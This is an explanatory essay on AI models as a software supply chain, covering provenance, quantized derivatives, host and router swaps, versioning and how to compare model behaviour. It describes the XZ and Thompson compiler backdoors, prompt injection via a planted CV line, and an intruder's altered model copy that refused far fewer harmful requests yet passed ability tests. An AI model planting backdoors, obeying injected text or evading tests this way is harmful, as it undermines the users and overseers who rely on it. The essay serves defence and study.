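# AI models as a software supply chain: provenance, derivatives and unnoticed model swaps in production

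## How software and AI models reach the people who use them

A software supply chain is the series of people, organisations and tools that a program passes through to reach its users. Programmers assemble most of a typical program from components that other people wrote, and those components contain further components. AI models now reach users in much the same way. For example, one company trains a model, another adapts it, a third runs it and sells access, and a fourth builds it into a product. Security engineers have methods for finding out what a program contains, where each part came from and whether anyone has altered it. How well those methods work for models depends on what each company passes to the next and who can change it along the way.

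The two supply chains also overlap, because companies need ordinary software to train and run a model. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that companies use to build and run AI systems. The projects depend directly on 4,664 components. Tracing those components' own dependencies leads to 11,508 packages, and the whole collection contains roughly 392 million lines of code.

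### How software travels

A dependency is a component that a program needs in order to work. If program A needs B, and B needs C, then C is an indirect dependency of A. The people who maintain A may never have heard of C, but a fault in C can still affect A's users.

Programmers write human-readable source code, and an automated process called a build turns it into the files a computer runs. Most users receive only those files, so someone who tampers with the build can add code that no one reading the source would find. One defence is the reproducible build, in which the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same file, so an outsider can repeat the build and compare the results.

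People compare files using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a different one. If the formula is sound, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. A publisher can also use a secret key to compute a digital signature for a file. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file.

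Producers give each release a version number, such as 5.6.1, to distinguish it from the previous one. A lockfile lists the exact version of every dependency, direct and indirect, and usually its hash, so that a programmer who builds the project a year later gets the same components. Buyers and operators of a program can ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes as a "list of ingredients" in *Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. When researchers report a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs to find which of its programs contain that component.

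An attack can get past all of these safeguards. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, investigated slow remote logins on some Linux machines, where a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to a backdoor, a hidden way in, inside a set of compression tools called XZ Utils. The attacker used an indirect dependency to reach OpenSSH, the program that handles the logins. Debian and several other versions of Linux modify OpenSSH to report to systemd, which starts and supervises other programs, and systemd's library depends on XZ's.

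Most of the malicious code sat in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The code that activated it appeared only in the release archives, the packages of source code from which Linux distributors build. During the build, it ran a script that rewrote the build instructions and inserted the backdoor. *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024), a statement by one of the project's maintainers, confirmed that someone using the name Jia Tan had created and signed the archives. The signature was genuine, and anyone who checked an archive against its published hash would have found a match. Comparing the archives with the repository would have exposed the extra code. Freund caught the backdoor because of the slow logins, before most Linux distributors had adopted the two affected releases.

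### The parts of a model

*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) divides the supply chain of language models into libraries, datasets, models and applications. A model usually arrives as a folder of files. By far the largest files hold the weights, which are the numbers that the developer's computers adjusted during training. There are often billions of them. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. A small configuration file records how the weights fit together, and another may hold default settings, such as how much randomness to allow in the answers.

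The folder also contains a tokenizer, which cuts text into short pieces called tokens and gives each a number. The numbering has to match the one the developer used in training, or the model receives nonsense. A language model only continues a sequence of tokens, so a chat template is needed to turn a conversation into a single sequence and mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that runs the main site for sharing open models, compares two models derived from Mistral-7B. One uses a pair of instruction markers around each user message, and the other uses a label with the speaker's role. Hugging Face's introductory post, also called *Chat Templates*, warns that using the wrong format usually causes "severe, silent performance degradation", with no error message. An edit to the template, a small text file, can therefore make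 a model perform much worse without changing its weights.

These files do nothing until serving software loads them. That software, often vLLM, also accepts requests over a network and returns the model's output. The company that builds the product then adds a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before every conversation. It may also add a search of its own documents, and filters that check the model's input and output. Because a filter can block an answer, rewrite it or make the model try again, Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a finished product can behave quite differently from the same model on its own. Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from an industry group, also lists caches, access controls and systems that spread requests over many machines. All of these parts look like a single application to the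 user, but each has its own dependencies and many have their own update schedule.

### The parties

A developer trains a base model, which is called open-weight if the developer lets anyone download, run and modify its weights. A modifier turns the base model into a derivative, a model with new weights made from the original ones. Modifiers do this by fine-tuning (training the model further on new data), by merging the weights of several models, or by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model takes fewer computing resources to run. Some fine-tuners publish a complete new set of weights, while others publish an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only with the base model it was trained for.

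A model hub, such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, stores models for others to download. A host runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it. A router passes customers' requests to one of many hosts, and a reseller sells access to a service that someone else runs. The deployer uses the model in a product, and the end user is the person who types the question.

In a 2025 post announcing a tool for signing models, Google describes three stages (training, fine-tuning and building the application) and says that different teams, and potentially different companies, usually handle them. But one company can fill several roles. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. In arrangements like these, the developer also supplies the computers for fine-tuning, so OpenAI is both developer and host, while the firms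 are modifiers and deployers.

### One question from end to end

A shop might have a customer-service assistant on its website. When a customer asks how to return a pair of shoes, the shop's software puts the system prompt in front of the question and sends both to a router, along with the name of the model to use. The router passes the request to a host, which runs a quantized copy of a fine-tune that a small firm made from a developer's open-weight base model.

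The developer can replace the base model's files on the hub without changing the model's name. If the small firm published a complete set of weights, its fine-tune is unaffected because it is a separate copy. If the firm published only an adapter, the host has to fetch the base model too, and an adapter on top of the wrong version can behave unpredictably. Whether the host receives the new files depends on how it requests them. According to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, the manual for a packaged version of vLLM, a host can request one exact revision of a model. If it leaves that setting blank, it gets the default version at the time. A host that records revisions or hashes would see the change, but the shop would not because it never deals with the hub.

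The small firm can also retrain the fine-tuned model and upload the result under the old name. Again, the host can find out about the change, but the shop can't. The hub, or someone who breaks into it, could also alter the files, which is one reason to sign models.

Next, the small firm, another user of the hub, or the host quantizes the fine-tune, storing its weights in fewer bits. Most developers store each weight in 16 bits, so an 8-bit version takes up about half the memory. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the quantized version often keeps the original's name even though its numerical behaviour differs.

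The host can change more than anyone else in the chain. The settings in Red Hat's manual let it choose the weights, revision, precision, tokenizer, chat template and any adapters, and override the default generation settings. The host also controls the model name included in each response. vLLM uses the name the host entered or, if the host entered none, the name or location of the model it loaded. The same name labels the host's own usage statistics. A shop that logs which model answered is therefore recording a label that the host can set to anything. The host's engineers can look up the real settings, but the router and the shop have to trust what the host tells them or notice a difference in the answers.

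The router's choice of host matters because different hosts may run different copies. One such company, OpenRouter, describes its default rule in its documentation, *Provider Routing*. OpenRouter first looks for hosts without significant outages in the past 30 seconds. It then picks one of the cheapest of these at random, weighting each by 1/*p*², where *p* is its price. If one host charges $1 per million tokens and another charges $3, the cheaper one is nine times as likely to get the request. If the first runs the model at 4 bits and the second at 8, two customers who ask the same question a minute apart may get answers from different copies. OpenRouter warns that quantized models may do worse on some prompts. It categorizes hosts by precision, but one category is "unknown". By default, a host that doesn't support one of the shop's settings may still receive the request and ignore that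 setting.

The shop can limit the router's choice by listing the hosts it accepts, requiring a certain precision and forbidding the router to try other hosts when the first choice fails. Nous Research's *Provider Routing*, a settings guide for an AI agent program, includes an example that allows only OpenAI to serve one of OpenAI's models, with the comment "never let a reseller serve this one". According to OpenRouter's *Models & Routing*, a shop can also list several models in order of preference, and OpenRouter will try the next one if the hosts of the first are down, have reached their request limits or refuse the request under their content rules. The shop knows that it has allowed this switch, just as it knows when it edits its system prompt or filters. Its customer sees only a chat window and an answer about shoes, and cannot tell which of these companies has changed something.

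### Holding a file or calling an endpoint

The host and the shop depend on the same model, but the host has it as a downloaded file, while the shop calls an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests and sends back answers.

A downloaded file stays the same until its holder replaces it. The holder can compute its hash, keep old versions, test a new one before switching and go back if the new one is worse. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that New Zealand's NCSC issued with cybersecurity agencies from seven other countries, recommends keeping a registry of the model versions that an organisation has verified, tested and approved. An organisation that holds the files can do this properly. The model's behaviour may still shift a little, because a new version of the serving software or of a processor's driver can alter the calculations,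 but a company that runs its own model usually controls those updates. It also needs the hardware and staff to run the model. A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that it was safe in the first place, as the XZ archives showed.

A company that calls an endpoint avoids most of that cost but gives up most of those checks. It has the model's name and an address but not its file, so it cannot compute a hash. If the person writing a bill of materials has no access to a component's file, CISA tells them to enter its hash as unknown. The company can undo a change to its own prompts or filters, but, as Cesarano and Monperrus stress, it cannot bring back an earlier model that the provider no longer serves. Some providers offer a snapshot, a name meant to stay with one fixed version. The customer relies on the provider to keep that version unchanged, and can use it only as long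 as the provider chooses to run it.

Because the weights are open, the shop could download the fine-tune, run it and compare its answers with the ones it gets through the router. As long as it only calls the endpoint, it can't inspect the weights any more directly than if the developer had never released them.

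## Where the comparison with software holds and where it fails

Engineers who want to protect models with the methods they use for software are relying on an argument from analogy:

1. A model is usually a third-party component. The company that uses it did not make it.
2. People reuse models in long chains, making new models out of existing ones.
3. Someone who trusts a model is mostly trusting its name.
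4. Software met the same conditions, and engineers developed controls for them.
5. So engineers should carry those controls over to models.

In testimony to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said that most AI developers combine ready-made components and adjust them, sometimes with only a few lines of code. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that modifiers often alternate between fine-tuning models for special purposes and merging them, and rarely leave machine-readable records.

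Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a model's name does not guarantee which model a user gets. A model's name on Hugging Face includes the name of the account that published it. If the owner deletes that account, SC Media reported, someone else can register its name, upload a different model under the same model name and receive the requests meant for the original. Unit 42 found models with abandoned account names in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues.

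*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), treats training as a build, a comparison Google (2023) had already drawn. The training data, the training software and the code that defines the model's structure are the source and dependencies, and the finished model is the package. Engineers already know how to track what goes into a package and how to stop people tampering with it, so Chaudhuri and colleagues see no need to start again. Such borrowing has worked before, as software engineers took the bill of materials from manufacturing (*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, 2025).

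Chaudhuri and colleagues' conclusion mainly concerns tampering and record-keeping, and they exclude the quality of a model's behaviour in a footnote. They distinguish attacks, in which someone maliciously alters software before delivery, from vulnerabilities, which are often unintended flaws. Google Cloud itself warns against applying software risk models to AI unchanged, and the Coalition for Secure AI considers traditional security measures insufficient on their own. A software control relies on certain facts about software, so it will work on models only if those facts, or something that serves the same purpose, also hold for models.

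### The code around the model

Cesarano and Monperrus divide the software behind an AI system into four layers. One collects and prepares data, another trains models, and a third connects a trained model to prompts, document searches, tools and filters, then runs the combined system. The fourth, beneath the others, is shared infrastructure such as build systems and monitoring.

To choose their 48 projects, they listed the jobs that the layers require and had a language model suggest open-source projects for each one. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI company's engineering blog, documented its use in production. They then used package managers to trace the projects' dependencies. The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, of which 51 million belong to the shared infrastructure. Their dependencies add another 309 million, or nearly four lines for every line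 that an operator chooses. A real company might use fewer projects or different ones, but the count also leaves out some code because it includes only direct dependencies for components written in C and C++.

Attackers already exploit this software. In early 2026, they used a compromised dependency to get into the automated build system of LiteLLM, a tool for calling many models, and published a release that stole cloud credentials and access keys. An attack like this requires no understanding of AI, and the ordinary defences apply.

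The dependency count therefore supports the analogy. Cesarano and Monperrus direct their criticism at trained weights and support it with reasoning and examples rather than the 392 million lines. They argue that AI systems lack what they call verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability.

### What the controls depend on

Reviewers can inspect a program because its source code lists the steps the computer will follow. Even without the source, a skilled engineer can often work out what a program does from the compiled file. Chaudhuri and colleagues concede that models can't be inspected this way. A model has too many weights for a person to analyse, so testers have to judge it from a small fraction of its possible inputs. The training data is the nearest thing to source code, but it is usually too large for people to review, and reading all of it wouldn't show what the model had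 learned. Lohn told Congress that there is "no good way to know if a downloaded model has a backdoor". *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes stricter checks on training and release, but acknowledges that subtle backdoors may still require tests designed for the particular task.

A reproducible build has to give the same file every time, and training usually doesn't. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations matters. In a common number format, adding 0.1 to 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 to 0.3 first gives 0.6. A large training run splits its sums among many processors, which may combine them in a different order each time, and the tiny differences grow over millions of steps. Cesarano and Monperrus write that, as a result, two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights.

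This leaves a "verifiability gap". If an attacker breaks into a training cluster and plants a backdoor, the developer's systems may still sign the model as genuine. Repeating the training on clean machines will produce a file that doesn't match, but the mismatch isn't evidence of tampering, because the files would differ even if nobody had interfered with the original run.

Cesarano and Monperrus call training "inherently" non-reproducible, which may be too strong. Chaudhuri and colleagues say only that reproducibility is much harder to achieve in training than in ordinary builds. But they also stress that training is slow and expensive, and few outsiders could afford to repeat a large run even if the result were exact. Some other steps, such as preparing data and quantizing a finished model, can give the same result every time, so outsiders can repeat them and compare hashes. Only the training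 itself then needs some other form of assurance from the developer.

Under a common convention for software version numbers, a change from 5.6.1 to 5.6.2 means that the maintainers promise only repairs, while a change to 6.0.0 means that programs built on version 5 may stop working. Maintainers can make that promise because a library has a written interface, which lists the requests it accepts and what it returns. A model's developer can number releases too, but nobody has a list of all the behaviour that customers rely on, so customers can't tell from the number whether the next release will be compatible with their software.

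Cesarano and Monperrus illustrate this versioning gap with an embedding model, which turns passages of text into lists of numbers so that a computer can find passages with similar meanings. If a company updates its embedding model but keeps its old search index, the new numbers no longer correspond to those in the index. The search still returns documents, but they are less relevant, and no package manager reports a conflict.

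Ordinary programs often fail with an error message that points to the faulty part, whereas a failing system built on a model tends to keep producing plausible answers. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine an assistant that gets worse during two weeks in which engineers rebuild its search index, tighten a filter and edit the system prompt. Response times and error rates look normal, and nobody can tell which change was responsible. They propose labeling every answer with the versions of the model, prompt, index and filters that produced it, and watching for shifts in measures such as refusal rate and answer length. A company that calls a model through an endpoint could watch for these shifts, but it would have to rely on the host to report the model's version.

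A model's ancestors and descendants are harder to trace than a program's. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train image generators. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the collection where feasible, but no system could list them all. Cesarano and Monperrus consider software easier to trace because its builds are deterministic and each product has a single parent. The single-parent claim is doubtful, since by their own count a typical program descends from many libraries. Determinism matters more, because it lets an engineer check a program's recorded history by rebuilding the program from the listed inputs and seeing whether the result matches. Checking a model's recorded history requires looking for evidence in the model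 itself.

### A patch and a retraining run

Suppose an image-reading library uses the length stated in each file without checking it. An attacker can state a false length and make the program write into memory that belongs to something else. The maintainer adds one line that rejects such files, releases the result as version 2.4.2 and announces that earlier versions are unsafe. Anyone can read the new line and try the attacker's file on the new version. Companies can search their SBOMs for the unsafe versions. Because the rest of the code is unchanged, there is little reason to expect the fix to break unrelated features such as image rotation.

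Suppose a model tells someone that two medicines are safe to take together when they are not. The developer has no line of code to correct, because the answer came from calculations with billions of weights, many of which also contribute to answers on other subjects. The developer can train the model further on corrected examples, but that may also make it refuse harmless questions about medicines or do worse at something unrelated. Even if the model then answers the original question correctly, it may still get a differently worded version wrong. Retraining also doesn't change derivatives that other people have already made, and the developer would have to test them to find out which share the fault. A shop or clinic that runs an assistant built on the model can patch its application in the ordinary sense by adding a filter for questions about medicines, but this leaves the model unchanged.

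Security researchers disagree about how to record faults of this kind. The standard catalogue for software, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each publicly known flaw a number. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVEs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". NVIDIA says any model with unrestricted access is open to manipulative prompts and attempts to extract its training data, so numbering these problems model by model would give users nothing they could act on. It makes one exception, for weights that someone has deliberately poisoned, because that fault is in a particular file.

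NVIDIA compares attacks on models with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form, for example, and a careless application passes it to the database. The database works as designed, and the fault lies in the application. But programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by using parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever the user types as data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a line in a CV telling a recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. The model processes instructions and data alike as a sequence of tokens, so no equivalent defence exists, and David C thinks there may never be one. NVIDIA may be right that a CVE number wouldn't help,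 but its comparison wrongly suggests that application developers can fully prevent these attacks. NVIDIA also publishes its own models, so it has an interest in where the blame falls.

The people who run the catalogues have not settled the matter either. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* from early 2025 report "surprisingly mixed results" from an AI working group survey of members on which cases deserve a number. The group emphasized that most issues arise in applications and not in the models themselves. MITRE, which maintains the CVE system, also keeps a list of general types of weakness. As of April 2026, its *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* contained only four entries, with a note that many reported AI vulnerabilities turn out to be common software faults. *FLARE-AI* (2026) counts just two CVEs related to machine learning, but that figure must leave out faults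 in the surrounding code, since NVIDIA cites CVEs in the training framework TensorFlow.

Even when a fault has a CVE number, it can be hard to tell which models it affected. *TAIBOM* (2025) examines CycloneDX, a common SBOM format that can attach CVEs to individual components. The format does not connect CVEs to stages of training, so a company that learns of a bug in a training library can't use CycloneDX to find the models the bug may have damaged.

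| Control | What it needs | How far a model meets the need |
|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | A file to check | Fully for a downloaded model, but an endpoint's customer has no file |
| Bill of materials | Components that the maker can list | Well for the surrounding software. For data and parent models, only if someone kept records |
| Source review | Instructions that a person can read | Well for code and templates, but not for weights |
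| Reproducible build | Identical output from identical inputs | Often for conversion steps such as quantization, rarely for training |
| Version number as a promise | A written interface | A number can identify a release but can't promise the same behaviour |
| CVE number and patch | A specific fault with a local repair | Well for serving software and applications. For weights, a planted backdoor is specific but still has no simple repair |

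### Is software any cleaner?

The table compares models with well-run software, and much software is not well run. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among 12 people from six US government agencies. One said that nobody is really reviewing open-source code. Some observed that buyers of commercial software know the vendor but can't see what happens inside the product. Vendors resisted requests for SBOMs or supplied partial ones, and different tools produced different SBOMs for the same program. One participant described gaps of several years between the report of a flaw and its patch. Participants also said that systems built on language models are still software, and that people who analyse them as AI miss most of the problem.

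These are the impressions of a dozen people, but the history of Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component called Log4j, supports some of them. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that Log4j sat as many as twelve layers down in some programs' dependencies. In some programming languages, a fix has to pass through several intermediate updates before it reaches the program at the top. SQL injection can be prevented completely, but according to David C, programmers generally adopted better defences only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

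*Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson's Turing Award lecture (1984), raises a deeper objection. It concerns compilers, the programs that turn source code into files a computer can run. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each new version has to be compiled by an older one.

Thompson first shows that a compiler can retain information that its source no longer contains. To add a new symbol for the vertical tab character, he puts the character's code number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. He can then replace the number in the source with the symbol itself, because the new compiler translates the symbol to 11. Each later compiler gets the number from the compiler that built it rather than from its source.

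He then uses the same trick to hide a backdoor. He alters the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it makes the program accept a password that he knows. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this, so he adds a second alteration that makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles a new version of itself. It does this with a self-reproducing program, one whose output includes a copy of its own text. Thompson compiles this version once, installs it and deletes the alterations from the source. The compiler and the login program now both have clean source code, but the backdoor returns every time someone rebuilds them. He concludes that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny will protect you" from untrusted code.

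Thompson's compiler, like a model, can contain behaviour that someone planted and that a reviewer cannot find by reading. Readable source is therefore less of an advantage for software than it first appears. But software has a countermeasure, which David A. Wheeler worked out in his PhD dissertation. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. The engineer also has the suspect compiler compile its own source. The two final files should be identical if nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler. An attacker could escape detection only by corrupting the unrelated compiler in a matching way. The method depends on compilers giving the same output every time, so it has no direct equivalent for model training.

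Companies have also long depended on services that change without notice. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a data supplier that changes how it cleans its data without announcing a new version. A search engine is even more like a hosted model, because its operator constantly adjusts the rankings behind the same address and outsiders can detect a change only by comparing results. Customers of a payment service, by contrast, rely on a short list of documented operations and can test each one. A model behaves more like a search engine, but companies often build it into their products as if it were a payment service.

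Some of the contrast with software therefore disappears. Unread source, missing SBOMs and late patches are mostly failures of effort or cooperation. A vendor could open its code to reviewers, and an agency with enough money could pay people to read it. A model's developer has the weights, training data and training records, but still can't determine from them how the model will behave, or repair one fault and be sure that nothing else has changed. More effort might eventually produce a way to do this, but none is available now.

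Controls that treat a model as a file, such as comparing hashes, are still useful, but a hash comparison is stricter than many users need. A quantized copy fails it even if it answers nearly every question the same way as the original, and a copy retrained to give dangerous advice fails it too.

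## What makes two models the same model

When people call two models the same, they may mean that the files match, that the names match, or that the models behave alike.

Two files are identical if their hashes match. A full comparison of two models needs a hash for every file in each model's folder. Comparing only the weights would miss a change to the tokenizer or the chat template.

Two models share a name if programs use the same string to call both. The name may be an alias, whose target can change, or a snapshot name, which is meant to always refer to one version. One model can also have several names. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is claude-sonnet-4-6 on Anthropic's service and anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-6 on Amazon's.

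Behaviour is harder to define, because a language model doesn't have one fixed answer to each prompt. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the serving software usually picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones, so each complete answer also has a probability. Two models behave identically if they give the same probability distribution over answers for every prompt.

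Few pairs of models meet that standard exactly, so a practical definition allows some difference and says how much. A common measure is the total variation distance. If *P*(*y*) and *Q*(*y*) are the probabilities that two models give to the answer *y* for a certain prompt, the distance is

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|

where the sum covers every possible answer. In words, take the difference between the two probabilities of each answer, ignore the minus signs, add up the differences and halve the total. The halving is there because any probability that one answer loses, other answers gain, so the sum counts each shift twice. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the models have no possible answer in common.

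Suppose one model answers a question with "yes" 70% of the time, says "no" 20% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, while another says "yes" 60% of the time, says "no" 20% and refuses 20%. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the distance, which is half their sum, is 0.1. The two models also differ by at most this much on any yes-or-no question about the answer, such as whether it is a refusal. Someone guessing which model wrote a single answer can be right at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

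The measured distance depends on what counts as a different answer. If a copy ends every reply with "I hope that helps" and the original never does, the distance between their full texts is 1, even if the advice is the same. A tester who first sorts the replies into refusals and non-refusals may get a distance of 0. Grouping answers never increases the distance, so a tester who uses broad groups can miss a change that matters.

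### Why averages mislead

The definition covers every prompt, so nobody can test it in full. Testers usually try a sample and report an average, which can hide a large change in a small share of requests.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of which ask for something harmful, and its model refuses 98% of those. Someone then replaces the model with a copy that refuses only 1% of the harmful requests and treats all others as before. Refusals of harmful requests fall from 980 to 10, so the safeguard is effectively gone, but only 970 of the million answers change. If the tester sorts answers into refusals and non-refusals, the average distance between the two models is 0.00097 across all requests and 0.97 across the harmful ones.

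The refusal rates are real figures from Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, which describes an altered copy of the model that an intruder put behind one of the company's endpoints. The notice reports that the alteration had no effect on two tests of the model's abilities.

A tester who draws 1,000 requests at random from this service has a 37% chance of getting no harmful ones. A few hundred harmful prompts would expose the change. A claim that two models are "within 0.01" of each other therefore means little unless it specifies the prompts and whether 0.01 is the average distance or the largest. Even the largest distance covers only the prompts tested. A copy with a backdoor that responds to a secret phrase could match the original on all of them.

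### Five hard cases

The three kinds of sameness often come apart:

| Case | Same file? | Same name? | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | No | Often | Often close, but only tests can show how close |
| Same weights, different chat template | Weights yes, template no | Usually | Yes for the same tokens, not necessarily for the same conversation |
| Adapter loaded at run time | Base model's files yes, but the adapter is an extra file | If the host chooses | Depends on the adapter |
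| Same weights, different hardware | Yes | Yes | Nearly, though individual answers can vary |
| One request in twenty goes to another model | For 19 requests in 20 | Yes | Within 0.05 if the choice is random |

Quantization rounds every weight it is applied to. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so if these are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.300 becomes about 0.302. Each error is tiny, but a model has billions of weights and the combined effect is hard to predict. Rounding is most likely to change an answer when the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Two hosts that offer 8-bit copies of the same model may have used different rounding methods, so their copies may not match each other either.

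A chat template affects only which tokens the model receives. If two setups differ only in their templates, an engineer who feeds both the same tokens will find no difference, but a customer who sends both the same conversation may find one, because the templates may turn it into different tokens.

A hosted model can behave differently depending on which interface customers use to reach it. *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior*, a forum post by researchers, compares two of OpenAI's interfaces for sending requests. The researchers expected the same models to behave alike through both but found differences, some of them substantial. They suspected that only fine-tuned models were affected but had not verified this.

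LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, replaces a table of weights *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two much narrower tables that the modifier has trained. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At a typical width of 16, *B* and *A* together contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. The serving software can apply this change while it handles a request, without altering the base model's files, so their hashes still match. To know what produced an answer, an inspector also needs the adapter's hash and a record of which requests used it.

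Hardware can affect a model's output because, as in training, rounding makes a total depend slightly on the order of the additions, and different processors may add in different orders. The order can also vary on a single processor, because serving software processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect how it splits up the sums. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the host is. The rounding differences usually have no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token.

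OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) gives an example of such variation. OpenAI asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars. It set the temperature to 0, so that the software should always choose the most probable token, and fixed the seed, the number that determines the random choices. The five requests still produced four different texts. Four of the answers agreed word for word until the middle of the third sentence, where one continued with "NASA" and the others with "scientists". OpenAI attributes such differences to the models' "inherent non-determinism" and gives no more specific cause, but two tokens with nearly equal probabilities would produce this pattern.

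Longer answers are more likely to diverge. If each token had a 0.1% chance of diverging, about 10% of 100-token answers would diverge, and about 63% of 1,000-token answers would. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that answers generally become less repeatable when a customer raises the maximum answer length.

A hosted model may therefore give different answers to the same prompt when nobody has changed anything. Any tolerance has to allow for this, and one unexpected answer is not evidence of a model swap. Customers have fewer ways to reduce the variation than they did in 2023. OpenAI's *Changelog* notes that GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature or return log probabilities, which show the model's probability for each token. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature as removed from the October 2026 version of its interface. Customers of these models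 have to send the same prompts many times and compare the answers with a statistical test.

In the last case, an endpoint randomly sends one request in twenty to another model. If the advertised model's distribution is *P* and the other's is *Q*, customers get 0.95*P* + 0.05*Q*. The distance from *P* is 0.05 × TV(*P*, *Q*), which can't exceed 0.05 however different the other model is, so the endpoint would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.05 on every prompt. Yet a customer whose program makes 20 requests per task has a 64% chance of getting the other model at least once during a task. If the endpoint instead chooses by subject, such as by sending all medical questions to the other model, the distance on those questions can be as high as 1.

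### What a name promises at an endpoint

Most customers of an endpoint rely on the name to identify the model, because they have no file to hash and comparing behaviour takes work. Developers differ in what they promise about their model names.

Some of OpenAI's model names are aliases that often switch to a different model. OpenAI changed the model behind chat-latest in August, October and November 2026, and recommends other models for finished products. The alias gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol. Many older snapshots have a date in their names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that snapshots let customers lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent", but the only name it lists for that model, gpt-6-astra, has no date.

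A "consistent" model can still change. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how it encoded images for them. The models kept their names but became better at understanding images, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their tests.

Anthropic's promise is more exact. It does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, and it releases each new version under a new ID. Customers can still confuse an ID with an alias. The name claude-opus-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while claude-opus-4-6 is a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its IDs starting with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic also says that the software around the weights can change, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the code that samples tokens. These updates occasionally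 cause minor differences in behaviour under the same model ID.

Google says that its stable models "usually don't change", but doesn't describe the exceptions. It points its "latest" aliases to each new release and promises to email customers two weeks beforehand. Google Cloud has aliases that switch automatically to the newest stable model.

Providers also differ in how much notice they give before retiring a snapshot. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It may also move faster for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. For instance, it announced on November 23, 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on January 22, 2027. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run. Requests to a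 retired model fail at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so customers notice that it is gone.

Responses also contain a model name. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* defines the "model" field as the model used for the response, and Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* defines a similar field, "modelVersion", as the version used. If a customer requests an alias and the field gives the exact version behind it, the customer can log the field to see when the alias moved. In OpenAI's example, though, the response repeats the name in the request. Neither definition covers numerical precision, templates or filters. The provider also controls the field, as a host controls the name in vLLM's responses.

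In 2023, OpenAI introduced a more informative field, the system fingerprint, which was a code for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. OpenAI expected its own updates to change the code a few times a year. Customers could see from a new code that something had changed, but not what it was or whether it mattered. The same code didn't guarantee the same text either. The five answers about Mars varied, though they all had the same fingerprint. OpenAI now marks both the fingerprint and the seed as deprecated, which means it discourages their use and may remove them.

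### How a name on a hub passes to a stranger

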